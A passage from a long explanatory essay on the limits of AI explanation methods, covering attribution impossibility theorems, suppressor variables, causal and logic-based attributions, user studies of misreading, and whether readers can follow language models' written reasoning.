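Suppose that when she sees −8 she answers "raise" with probability t. This probability is the same for both models because she sees the same number, so she is right with probability t if the lender uses Model B and 1 − t if it uses Model A. Whatever rule she uses, the two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if she ignored the attribution and guessed.

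The theorem extends this to every pair of behaviours she might want to tell apart. Specificity is her chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is her chance of being right when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model on which her rule does worst. For any complete and linear attribution method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A perfect test would score 1 on both. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant's value and any attribution, some model has both. Any summary leaves things out, so some pairs of models will share an attribution. More importantly, some pair with the same attribution always differs in exactly the respect the reader is asking about.

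The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the baseline includes cases outside the range she is asking about. One such case is enough.
- The lender could be using any of a rich class of models, including ones made of straight segments joined together. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

The theorem holds even if the applicant knows her own value and the baseline. Knowledge that rules out some of the models would help her. For example, if she knew that this lender always penalises extra cards, she could reject Model B, but she would have learned this from somewhere other than the chart.

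The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that people who read attributions of real models will be wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. In one of their families of models, each model has the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the case to explain is x = 1. If the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1, and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 per cent of the time.

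Someone who used the sign of the attribution to guess the direction would be right 70 per cent of the time, only one point more often than someone who always guessed that the output would fall. The sign is therefore a poor guide to the direction, but a reader who knew the formula could work out a from the size of the attribution and then calculate the slope exactly.

### Eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, made up of five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three sets of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions would have answered two questions: was the output higher when the feature went up than when it went down, and was it unusually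 sensitive to the feature?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better, but only on some of the tables. The researchers suspect this is because networks trained on tables can be quite simple. No method did much better than guessing on the images.

For the question about direction, the researchers used the rule that a high attribution means increasing the feature would raise the output. Some people Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed the opposite, that you should increase a factor that counts against you. Reversing the rule wouldn't help, because both versions amount to random guessing.

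These results explain why a confident answer is unjustified, but they don't explain why people give one. The applicant with seven cards could read her −8 and say that she can't tell. The results also don't explain why readers who do answer tend to make the same few assumptions. We still need an account of how people reason, such as abduction or over-generalisation, to explain that. An explanation can leave the question open and its reader can also make a mistake in reasoning.

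### A slow clock

Sometimes the attribution would be no help even if the reader knew exactly how the model worked, because her question is about the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two features, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y that the model has to predict. Y and X₂ are independent, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model simply adds the features:

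X₁ + X₂ = (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y

We do this when we read a slow clock. Let Y be the true time in minutes after noon, X₁ the time the clock shows, and X₂ the number of minutes it is slow. At one minute past noon, a clock that is five minutes slow shows four minutes to noon, so X₁ = −4. The model adds 5 and gets the correct time, Y = 1.

With a baseline of zero for both features, the attributions are −4 for the time shown and +5 for the slowness. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and they describe the calculation correctly. But the larger one belongs to the slowness, which by itself contains no information about what time it is.

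X₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the medical example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may have to adjust for age to tell whether a reading is high.

Suppose, with invented figures, that normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the model scores patients by how far their pressure is above normal. A reading of 140 is 20 above normal at age 40 but only 5 above at age 70. If the average patient is 50, the 70-year-old's age gets an attribution of −10. Someone reading this attribution might conclude that getting older protects people from the disease, but the model only uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

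The same ambiguity can affect audits for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to remove irrelevant variation from other features. A large attribution doesn't show whether the model uses the attribute this way or in some other way, as with the woman whose district topped her chart.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when the noise doesn't cancel perfectly. In their example, one feature contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. If the correlation is c and the standard deviations of the noise are s₁ and s₂, the best linear model gives the second feature −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of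 0.8, that ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative feature gets slightly more weight in absolute terms than the informative one.

Wilming and colleagues found that most of the popular methods they studied, including SHAP, give importance to the suppressor. Tests of accuracy don't reveal a problem, because they often work by removing a feature and checking whether predictions get worse. If we stop correcting for the clock's slowness, our estimates of the time do get worse. A simpler model doesn't solve the problem either, since a model that adds two numbers is already about as transparent as a model can be.

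Haufe and colleagues want methods to label a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the target. One can fairly object that this is the wrong standard for explaining a model. An engineer deciding which inputs she can delete needs to know that the model relies on how slow the clock is. The +5 is useful to her, but the corresponding number for age is misleading to someone trying to learn what causes a disease.

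### Three questions in one chart

Readers easily merge three questions, which the clock helps to separate:

| Question | Answer for the slowness of the clock |
|---|---|
| What did the model compute? | It added 5 to the time shown. |
| How would its output change? | It would rise by 1 if someone typed 6 instead of 5 and left the time shown alone. It would stay the same if the clock really became a minute slower, because the time shown would drop by a minute. |
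| What is true in the world? | How slow the clock is has nothing to do with what time it is. |

The second question has two answers because changing an entry in a form differs from changing the thing it describes. If Alex pays off a loan, the share of his available credit that he uses may change too. A counterfactual explanation that changes only one entry may therefore describe an applicant he can't become.

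Even if following a recommendation changes a model's output, it may not change what the model is trying to predict. Haufe and colleagues warn that treating a symptom can change a model's prediction without affecting the condition that causes the symptom. Similarly, Alex might raise his score to 50 without becoming any more likely to repay. That may not bother Alex, who wants the higher limit, but it should concern the lender.

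A ranking of features may describe only one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in order. They also found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. If a lender retrains its model with a different random seed, two interchangeable features can swap places. An applicant who learns that her income mattered more than her debts may therefore have learned very little about lending, because that order may hold for only one training run.

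Low importance can be just as misleading about causes. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that affects the outcome only through a second feature. For example, training might raise someone's pay only by improving her skills. If a model already includes a measure of her skills, adding data about her training doesn't improve its predictions, so SHAP gives the training little importance. But more training would still raise her pay.

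### When attributions are enough

One exception to the impossibility theorem is a linear model, in which every extra card has the same effect. If the applicant with seven cards knew that the model was linear and that the average was five, she could work out from her −8 that each card lowers her score by 4 points, because she holds two more than average.

For very small changes, she could use the gradient, which is the slope of the output at her current value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, where the slope exists, it reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even then, because they also depend on how the model treats people in the baseline, who may be very different from her. The gradient distinguishes the two models in the card example, where it is −7 under Model A and +5 under Model B.

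But a gradient gives little information about the effects of larger changes. Under Model B, closing one card would lower her score from 1 to −4, as expected from the gradient, but closing two would raise it to 9. She could find this out by querying the model with different numbers of cards. For continuous features, though, any guarantee from a limited number of queries depends on the assumption that the output can't change too abruptly.

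She couldn't learn from a gradient or a query whether a feature is related to the target in the real world. For linear models, the Pattern method tests this by measuring how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. The slowness of the clock doesn't vary with the true time, so it gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the method to more complicated models by applying it near one case at a time. This version needs enough representative training data close to that case. It also establishes only an association, so a symptom would still count as important for predicting its disease.

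### Causal attribution

Some researchers want attributions to reflect causes. Flaxman and colleagues define the effect of a feature X on an outcome Y as

E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]

Here E means the average, and "do" means that someone sets X to that value instead of observing it. The two values are one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean. This quantity describes the outcome itself and need not involve any model's predictions.

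Causal effects are difficult to estimate without an experiment. Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network, FADO, to estimate them from a new table of data, using artificial datasets in which the true effects were known. In two tests on nonlinear data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.50 and 0.64 for SHAP. The correlation fell to 0.83 when hidden factors influenced the data. It was 0.79 for linear data with normally distributed noise, where the direction of cause and effect often can't be recovered from observations.

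Flaxman and colleagues also tested FADO on data from a real marketing experiment, after adding a noisy copy of the outcome to the data. Changing the copy could not affect whether customers visited the website, but FADO estimated that it had an effect of about one standard deviation. It estimated almost no effect for the marketing e-mail, which was the real treatment. It did better on 124 randomised trials without such decoys, where its estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the trial results. The researchers recommend it for ranking features, not for measuring the size of effects.

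Other methods explain individual outcomes but need a causal model to start with. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, propose a version of Shapley values that gives zero to any variable that could not have affected the outcome. Calculating these values requires knowledge of the mechanisms by which the variables affect one another. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that data almost never identify such a model uniquely, and that models which fit the same observations can give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Choosing a causal model can therefore reintroduce the ambiguity that a causal explanation is supposed to remove.

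*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) likewise takes a diagram of causes as given, and its attributions are meant to change if the diagram does. Methods called "causal" don't always estimate effects in the world, either. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) follows each feature's direct and indirect influence on a model's output through a causal diagram, but its stated goal is to explain individual predictions, not to estimate causal effects in a population. Reading its numbers as the effects of a policy would be the same mistake people make with simpler attribution charts.

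All these methods depend on choices that the reader may never see. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The choice of baseline, for example, can reverse the sign of an attribution. If we compare our slow clock with one that is six minutes slow instead of a correct one, the attribution for slowness changes from +5 to −1.

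### Explanations that guarantee an output

Logic offers a different approach, in which an explanation states exactly what it guarantees. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe "abductive explanations", which are sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction. A set S qualifies if it meets two conditions:

1. Every possible input that has the same values as this case on the features in S gets the same prediction.
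2. The first condition fails if we remove any feature from S.

For Alex, such an explanation might be that his payment record and the share of credit he is using are enough for a refusal, whatever the other four facts about him are. It is called abductive after a branch of logic that looks for hypotheses from which an observation would follow, and the name has little to do with guessing at the best explanation. Once we have verified that the set of facts is enough, the prediction follows from it by deduction, and no rival explanation could make the guarantee false.

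Létoffé and colleagues use a small model to compare this with SHAP. Its output depends on two features, each of which is either 0 or 1:

| | Second feature is 0 | Second feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First feature is 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. The first feature guarantees this output by itself, so the abductive explanation contains only that feature. SHAP gives the same feature a score of zero. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Learning the first feature raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if we learn it before the second feature, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if we learn it after. These effects cancel out, so SHAP credits the whole 0.25 difference between the output and the average to the second feature.

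Létoffé and colleagues call this result misleading, and it would mislead anyone who took zero to mean that the first feature didn't matter. But the SHAP score is a correct average of the feature's contributions, whereas an abductive explanation identifies features that together guarantee the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues also built a replacement for SHAP that scores features by their role in sufficient sets, and compared the two rankings on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a simple dataset about irises to zero on images of handwritten digits. So for some models, a feature's rank depends heavily on which of the two methods is used.

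An abductive explanation can still leave the applicant's question open. In the small model, changing the first feature to 0 would raise the output to 1.5 if the second feature stayed at 1, but lower it to −0.5 if the second feature also became 0. The explanation includes only the first feature, so she can't tell from it which output to expect.

The guarantee is also hard to obtain. Checking every possible input requires a precise logical description of the model, and for complex models the computation can be too slow. In that case, Létoffé and colleagues check only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This is much faster, but an applicant outside the sample could match Alex on every listed feature and still be approved.

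## Whether people notice what an explanation does not say

Readers could avoid most of these mistakes by noticing that an explanation doesn't answer their question. The three accounts differ on what would help them. For Alex, whose lender refused him a higher credit limit, the possible remedies are seeing more cases, learning how explanation methods work, reading a note about what his chart covers, or dealing with a lender that uses a simpler model.

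| Change | If readers reason by abduction | If readers over-generalise | If the explanation leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cases | Helps if a case conflicts with what they supposed | Helps if the cases are varied, but may do harm if they are all alike | Helps only if the cases themselves contain the answer |
| More expertise | Helps them think of other reasons for what they see | Helps them expect the model to treat people differently | Helps them realise that they can't answer |
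| A note about scope | Helps by suggesting another reason for what they see | Helps if it names the people and values covered | Helps them decline to answer, but not to answer correctly |
| A simpler model | Helps little | Makes many of their generalisations true | Helps if only one answer remains possible |

For example, with a simpler model, Alex might safely apply his ICE curve to other people, but he could still be wrong to think a downward bar means he has had too few loans.

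The accounts also differ on what readers will do if they can answer "I don't know." If the only problem were that explanations leave questions open, careful readers would give that answer.

### Two hundred readers

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues gave readers that option. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79 per cent of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants imagined a home health service whose model used facts such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI) to rate people's risk of a chronic disease as high or low. Each participant saw four explanations:

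- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relies on each fact overall. Unlike Alex's chart, it doesn't show whether a fact counts for or against anyone.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one person's result changes as two facts vary and the rest stay fixed, much like an ICE curve for two facts at once.
- **Counterfactual:** the smallest change that would have given one person the opposite result.
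- **The model itself:** either a decision tree or the equation of a logistic regression with a table of its coefficients.

Each explanation concerned a different disease and a different person, so that participants couldn't combine what they learned. After each one, they judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, one counterfactual gave the glucose level and BMI that would have put someone in the low-risk group. Readers could infer that lowering BMI alone would not have been enough, but not that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven facts.

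| Explanation | Right about the settled statement | Right about the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' logistic regression. For example, the coefficient for counterfactuals is 0.53, so the odds of a correct answer were e^0.53, or 1.7, times those for the model itself. The success rate for counterfactuals was 39 per cent, which is odds of 0.64. Dividing by 1.7 gives odds of 0.38 for the model itself, or about 27 per cent.

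Someone guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. With three of the four explanations, readers did worse than that on the open statements, so something other than chance drew them towards "true" or "false".

On average, they chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was right for four. Together with the percentages in the table, this implies that they chose it for about 28 per cent of the statements the explanation left open and 19 per cent of those it settled. The difference is small, and some of them probably chose "cannot infer" because they were confused, not because they had noticed a gap.

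These results suggest that openness isn't the whole problem, because readers could easily say that a question was open and usually didn't. Over-generalisation doesn't explain the errors very well either, at least in the sense of applying one person's explanation to other people, because none of the four open statements about the decision tree involved doing that. Three of them were claims that particular facts had mattered most to someone's result. Readers who agreed had inferred a claim about importance from the facts in front of them, as most of the people interviewed about Alex's counterfactual did.

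Prior beliefs about diabetes may also explain the low score for feature importance. One of the open statements was that increasing someone's BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people already believe this about diabetes, so they could have answered "true" without inferring anything from the chart. Abductive readers would also use such beliefs when looking for a supposition that fits the chart. To distinguish abduction from answering by prior belief alone, researchers would need facts that nobody has beliefs about, like the symptoms of Lombrozo's alien diseases.

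### Confidence in the wrong answer

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 72 for settled statements and only slightly lower, 67, for open ones, which they usually got wrong.

With all four explanations, people who were right about a settled statement were more confident than people who were wrong. But for open statements, people who correctly answered "cannot infer" were less confident than those who answered "true" or "false". This difference was significant for feature importance and the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

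Xuan and colleagues conclude that people who don't know an explanation's limits are overconfident. That is plausible, but someone who chooses "cannot infer" because she is unsure will also report low confidence, even if she hasn't noticed any limit. Less confident participants did choose "cannot infer" slightly more often than average, but the difference was not significant.

### Do easier explanations mislead more?

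The researchers' main conclusion is that comprehension is a "double-edged sword", because people are more likely to over-interpret explanations they find easy to understand. The best evidence comes from comparing decision surfaces with counterfactuals. In the decision tree version, both came with the same open statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential facts. Readers understood the surface much better than the counterfactual, but were significantly less likely to notice that it didn't show whether the statement was true.

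The model itself, used as an explanation, doesn't fit the pattern. Readers understood it about as poorly as counterfactuals and rated it by far the hardest of the four explanations. If difficulty made people cautious, they should have noticed its gaps most often. Yet in the regression, only counterfactuals differed significantly from it on the open statements. The claim that easy explanations mislead more therefore depends mainly on how well people did with counterfactuals.

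The claim also doesn't seem to hold for individual readers. If understanding an explanation led people to read too much into it, those who did best on the settled statements should have done worst on the open ones. They did not differ significantly from everyone else on the open statements.

Participants rated counterfactuals the least detailed of the four explanations, which suggests another reason why they did better. People may notice more easily that something is missing when an explanation seems to lack detail. A counterfactual lists two numbers, whereas a decision surface fills a whole chart. But some of the correct answers could also come from confusion, since a reader who answers "cannot infer" to everything gets every open statement right. Four explanations are too few to separate these possibilities.

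An explanation that looks simple can also mislead people about what it does show. Some explanations of language models shade each word of a text according to its influence on the output. The shading shows importance directly, but irrelevant features, such as a word's length, still affect how important readers think the word was.

### Assuming there is an answer

Readers may also assume that an explanation contains the answer to any question they are asked about it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. They use this expectation to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If a doctor tells a patient that a lower BMI and less glucose in her blood would put her at low risk, the patient will probably assume these factors matter most, because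 a helpful doctor would have mentioned anything more important.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) cites social scientists who regard explanations as a form of conversation and want the people who design explanations to follow Grice's maxims. The algorithms that generate counterfactuals don't follow these maxims, because they search for a small change rather than the most important factors. The patient's inference is a good one when she is listening to a doctor, but not when she is reading the output of such an algorithm.

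An experiment is also a kind of conversation, so a cooperative participant in Xuan and colleagues' study would expect to find the answer in the explanation. The "cannot infer" option should have weakened this expectation, but people used to tests where such an option is only occasionally right would be reluctant to choose it half the time.

The conversational reading overlaps with the abductive account. When the patient wonders why the doctor mentioned BMI and glucose, she guesses at a reason that would make sense of the remark. But she is explaining the doctor's choice of what to say, whereas an abductive reader of Alex's chart is explaining a model's behaviour.

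Researchers could separate the two by telling half the participants that a computer program had produced the chart before anyone thought of the question. If people rely on cooperation, this group should answer "cannot infer" more often. If they are trying to make sense of the model, being told this should make little difference. Researchers could also show the chart without a statement and ask people to write down what they can tell from it, so that any unsupported claims would be their own.

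### Data scientists

People who know how SHAP works should also know what it leaves out, so expertise might protect against misreading. In Xuan and colleagues' study, each step up a five-level education scale was associated with about 0.17 more correct answers to the four open statements. A technical background and self-rated knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference, but only seven participants rated their knowledge as moderate or higher.

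Kaur and colleagues studied people who knew much more, 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They gave them a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, along with a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each factor, so anyone can see how it works by plotting the curves.

The researchers had planted problems in the data. For 10 per cent of the people with high incomes, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average age in the dataset. The charts therefore showed a spike at 38, but only four of the 11 data scientists questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six kinds of problem the researchers were looking for, and rated their confidence in their understanding of the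 charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the factor names so that the least important factor appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they thought it just as ready to deploy. One person who saw the unaltered charts approved of the model's prediction of higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. This looks like abduction, but the participant used it to justify the model rather than to question it.

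Few participants could say what the scores on a chart's axis represented. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6 per cent described them accurately, and for charts of the whole model, 1.9 per cent did. About half didn't understand the axes at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that someone knows what a score means or what it leaves out.

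Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts found a more specific misunderstanding when they interviewed data scientists about "feature importance". *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, describes two techniques with this name. One changes a person's age slightly and measures how the prediction moves. The other replaces the age with every other possible age and measures the average difference. The second can show that being 25 mattered, but not what would happen if the person were older or younger. Many interviewees expected things the techniques don't provide, and some thought feature importance combined the two. Some data scientists may therefore make the same mistake as lay readers who take Alex's bars for advice about what to change.

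Experts can also be cautious without knowing exactly what to be cautious about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to explore a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices averaged 80.9 per cent correct and the experts 74.2 per cent, with similar confidence. With groups this small, the gap has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

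Novices and experts differed more clearly in how they worked. Novices built stories from the charts. One said that passengers with expensive tickets survived more often because they were probably in safer parts of the ship with more boats, although the chart showed only how the model used fares. Experts were more sceptical, but several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told the sources apart.

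One expert did notice that the charts left unexplained whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. He couldn't find out, and decided he couldn't confidently base decisions on the charts. His doubt was justified, because a SHAP value is not a slope. If he had simply distrusted the tool, he would not have known which conclusions to avoid.

None of these studies asked experts to separate the questions an explanation answers from those it leaves open, as Xuan and colleagues asked lay readers to do. The studies show that experts misread explanations, but not how often experts would say "cannot infer".

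### Predicting a model's answers

People can do well when an explanation contains what they need. In an experiment by Rawshan and colleagues, 335 people predicted a model's classifications. Those who could see feature attributions while answering did significantly better than those who never saw an explanation, and slightly better than those who saw only importance scores. The researchers had excluded another 165 recruits who failed a comprehension test, so the results come from people who had shown that they understood the display.

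Asking everyone to describe their reasoning on every trial would have taken too long. Instead, Rawshan and colleagues built CoAX, a computer model of how people use explanations, and checked which of several strategies best matched each person's answers. In the strategies that rely on memory, a simulated reader compares a new case with earlier ones. Each earlier case gets a weight:

weight = e^(−αd) ÷ √t

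Here d is how much the two cases differ, t is the time since the reader saw the earlier case, and α is how strongly she favours similar cases. The probability that she gives an answer is the total weight of the earlier cases with that answer, divided by the total weight of all the cases she remembers.

For example, suppose she remembers a high-quality wine from four steps ago (d = 0.5) and a low-quality wine from one step ago (d = 1). If α is 1, their weights are 0.30 and 0.37. The new wine is more like the high-quality one, but she is only 45 per cent likely to say that it is high quality, because her memory of the low-quality wine is more recent.

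The strategies varied most among people who saw importance scores. The shares below are ranges across the three datasets.

| What the reader does | Share of test sessions |
|---|---|
| Decides which way each fact points, then adds up the scores | 37–39% |
| Recalls cases that are similar on the facts with the highest scores | 18–37% |
| Watches the same few facts every time and ignores the scores | 22–35% |
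| Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the facts | 3–7% |

When people could see signed attributions, adding up the bars was the strategy that best matched each person's answers, except for those who seemed to answer at random. Adding up the bars requires neither abduction nor generalisation from other cases, because the bars already show which way each fact counts. When the researchers removed the bars, 32 to 65 per cent of people kept trying to add up the facts' effects from memory. The rest went back to looking at a few facts.

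Adding up importance scores is more revealing, because the scores do not show which outcome a feature favours and readers have to decide that themselves. In the interviews, one student decided that low sulphates pointed to one type of wine and high sulphates to the other. The feature importance charts in Xuan and colleagues' study also left out the direction, and about 80 per cent of readers did not notice. Here, supplying the direction was the most accurate strategy for people with importance scores.

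Rawshan and colleagues' participants had learned the model's answers to ten practice cases, so they had evidence about the directions, whereas Xuan and colleagues' readers had only one chart and their existing beliefs. Filling a gap is therefore not always a mistake, and seeing more cases can help people do it well even when the explanation stays the same.

Most of these strategies are inductive, since readers use earlier cases to judge new ones. None requires them to ask why the model behaves as it does. But this is weak evidence against the abductive account, because CoAX could select only from the strategies the researchers gave it, and people can predict classifications without wondering about the reasons for them. The participants also had no "cannot infer" option, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would notice a question the explanation left unanswered.

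CoAX also isn't clearly the best description of what people did. It predicted individual answers more accurately than three ordinary machine-learning models, but the researchers also used a measure that penalises complicated models, where lower scores are better. For people who saw attributions, CoAX scored 25.7 on it, while a small neural network with no built-in assumptions about how people reason scored 21.3.

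The same three researchers tested a harder task in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). They asked 340 people to predict a neural network's answers, and to change one fact about a case so that the network's answer would change. Participants used a simplified version of the network, which was a decision tree, a list of weights to multiply by the facts, or both. The weights helped most with wine, where the facts had roughly linear effects, while the decision tree helped most with judging whether mushrooms were edible, where the effects were not close to linear. This suggests that a simple explanation works best when its form suits the model.

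Both kinds of explanation showed what a change would do, which Alex's feature attribution did not. A reader could see from the sign of a weight whether to raise or lower a fact's value, or find the threshold in the tree that led to the other answer. But people were still less accurate at changing the network's answers than at predicting them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of reasoning backwards from the desired answer. So people may still make some mistakes about what to change even when the explanation contains enough information to work it out.

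## Whether people can follow a language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Readers have to work out what they can conclude about the model from this text, even though it may seem easier to understand than a chart because they can read it without learning what a SHAP value is.

A language model's written reasoning reads like a person thinking aloud. As TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025) points out, it often contains phrases like "hmm" and "but wait", though the model may not use them for the same purpose as a person. Fyshe argues in *Unreliable narrators* that we can usually assume people's words match their thoughts when they think aloud, but that we can't assume this about language models.

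Suppose a model writes that 16 students are left in a dance class, and then works out a quarter of 16. A reader will probably suppose that it used 16 because it had just calculated that number. The text doesn't state this, since its sentences are about students and not about the model. The reader imagines a thinker for whom each step led to the next, because that would explain why the steps come in this order. This is an abduction, and we should expect it if people understand AI systems with the same folk concepts they use for each other. (A reader could also reach the same belief by induction, by generalising from people who think aloud.)

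### Deleting one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps depend on which. They treated each sentence as a step and defined dependence by deletion:

1. Choose a target step in a reasoning text.
2. Delete one earlier step and keep all the others.
3. Have the model write the target step again.
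4. If the new step differs in meaning from the old one, the target depended on the deleted step.

This works because a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each time using everything written so far. The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could change the result. They never deleted the step just before the target, because the model would have written it again. Another language model rated how similar the old and new steps were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

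The researchers used two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, to produce 30 reasoning texts about 15 school maths problems. Both models solved all the problems. The researchers then made 50 questions from these texts. Each question showed a text up to the target step and marked four earlier steps, exactly one of which would change the target step if deleted. As a hint, it also showed the beginning of what the model wrote in place of the target step after that deletion.

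The 80 participants all had English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and high scorers earned a bonus. On average they got 29 per cent of the questions right, while guessing would get about 25 per cent. The best participant got 48 per cent. Participants did no better if they had a scientific or technical background, used AI more often, or spent longer on a question.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 10 of the 25 (40 per cent). The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, which is impossible with 25 questions. Someone who guessed would get at least 10 of the 25 right about 7 per cent of the time, so the popular answers were not clearly better than guesses.

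Participants answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent for Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that something in its texts led people towards the wrong steps. But the study used only about 25 questions for each model, so the gap could be due to the particular questions.

### James's sprints

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to calculate how far he runs in total. Here is the reasoning text, shortened except where quoted.

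| Step | Option | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | James is doing sprints |
| 2 | B | He runs three sprints three times a week, each of 60 m |
| 3 | | The task is to find the weekly total |
| 4 | C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| 5 | D | The first job is to understand the parts of the problem |
| 6 | | He does three sprints a session and three sessions a week |
| Target | | "Each sprint is 60 meters." |

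The question is which of the four marked steps is missing when the model begins its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres.

Deleting B makes no difference because the model can still find the 60 metres in the problem itself. Deleting C makes the model start its calculation differently, but it would presumably still use the 60 metres and get the right answer, 540. Someone who chose B may therefore have understood the reasoning. The test counts a dependence on filler that few readers have reason to care about.

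Some other questions have the same problem. In one, the model calculates that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on an earlier step that calculated the discounted price. The right answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to stating the total. A reader might well care whether a model checks its work, but could not tell from the text that the check depended on the opening sentence.

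The test can also miss real dependencies. In a question about sheep, the target step multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to find how many Charleston has. Most participants chose the step that introduced the fact that Charleston has four times as many. The test counted this answer as wrong because the text repeats the fact just before the target, so deleting the first copy had no effect. The model needed one of the two copies, but the test deletes only one at a time.

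Turning off randomness causes another difficulty because the model then always picks the most probable next word, even if another is almost as probable. A deletion that lowers a word's probability from 51 to 49 per cent can therefore change the sentence as much as one that lowers it from 99 to 1 per cent.

People seem to do better when one step depends on another as part of the argument. Most participants correctly saw that the model took a quarter of 16 because an earlier step left 16 students in the class. But Levy and colleagues didn't report separate scores for questions like this and questions about filler, so we can't tell how much of the low average is due to filler.

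Participants knew from the instructions that they had to find the step whose absence would change the target. The result therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how a model will continue when a sentence is missing, not that they misunderstand the reasoning in the text. It is also weak evidence for abduction in particular, because someone who chose B might have supposed that the model got the number from that step, or might just have looked for a step that mentioned 60 metres.

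### Which steps change the answer

A better test would check whether a step affects the model's answer and not just its next sentence. It would also run the model many times, so that a near tie between two words could not decide the result. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, do both. They define the importance of a step as

probability of reaching the final answer after the step − probability before it

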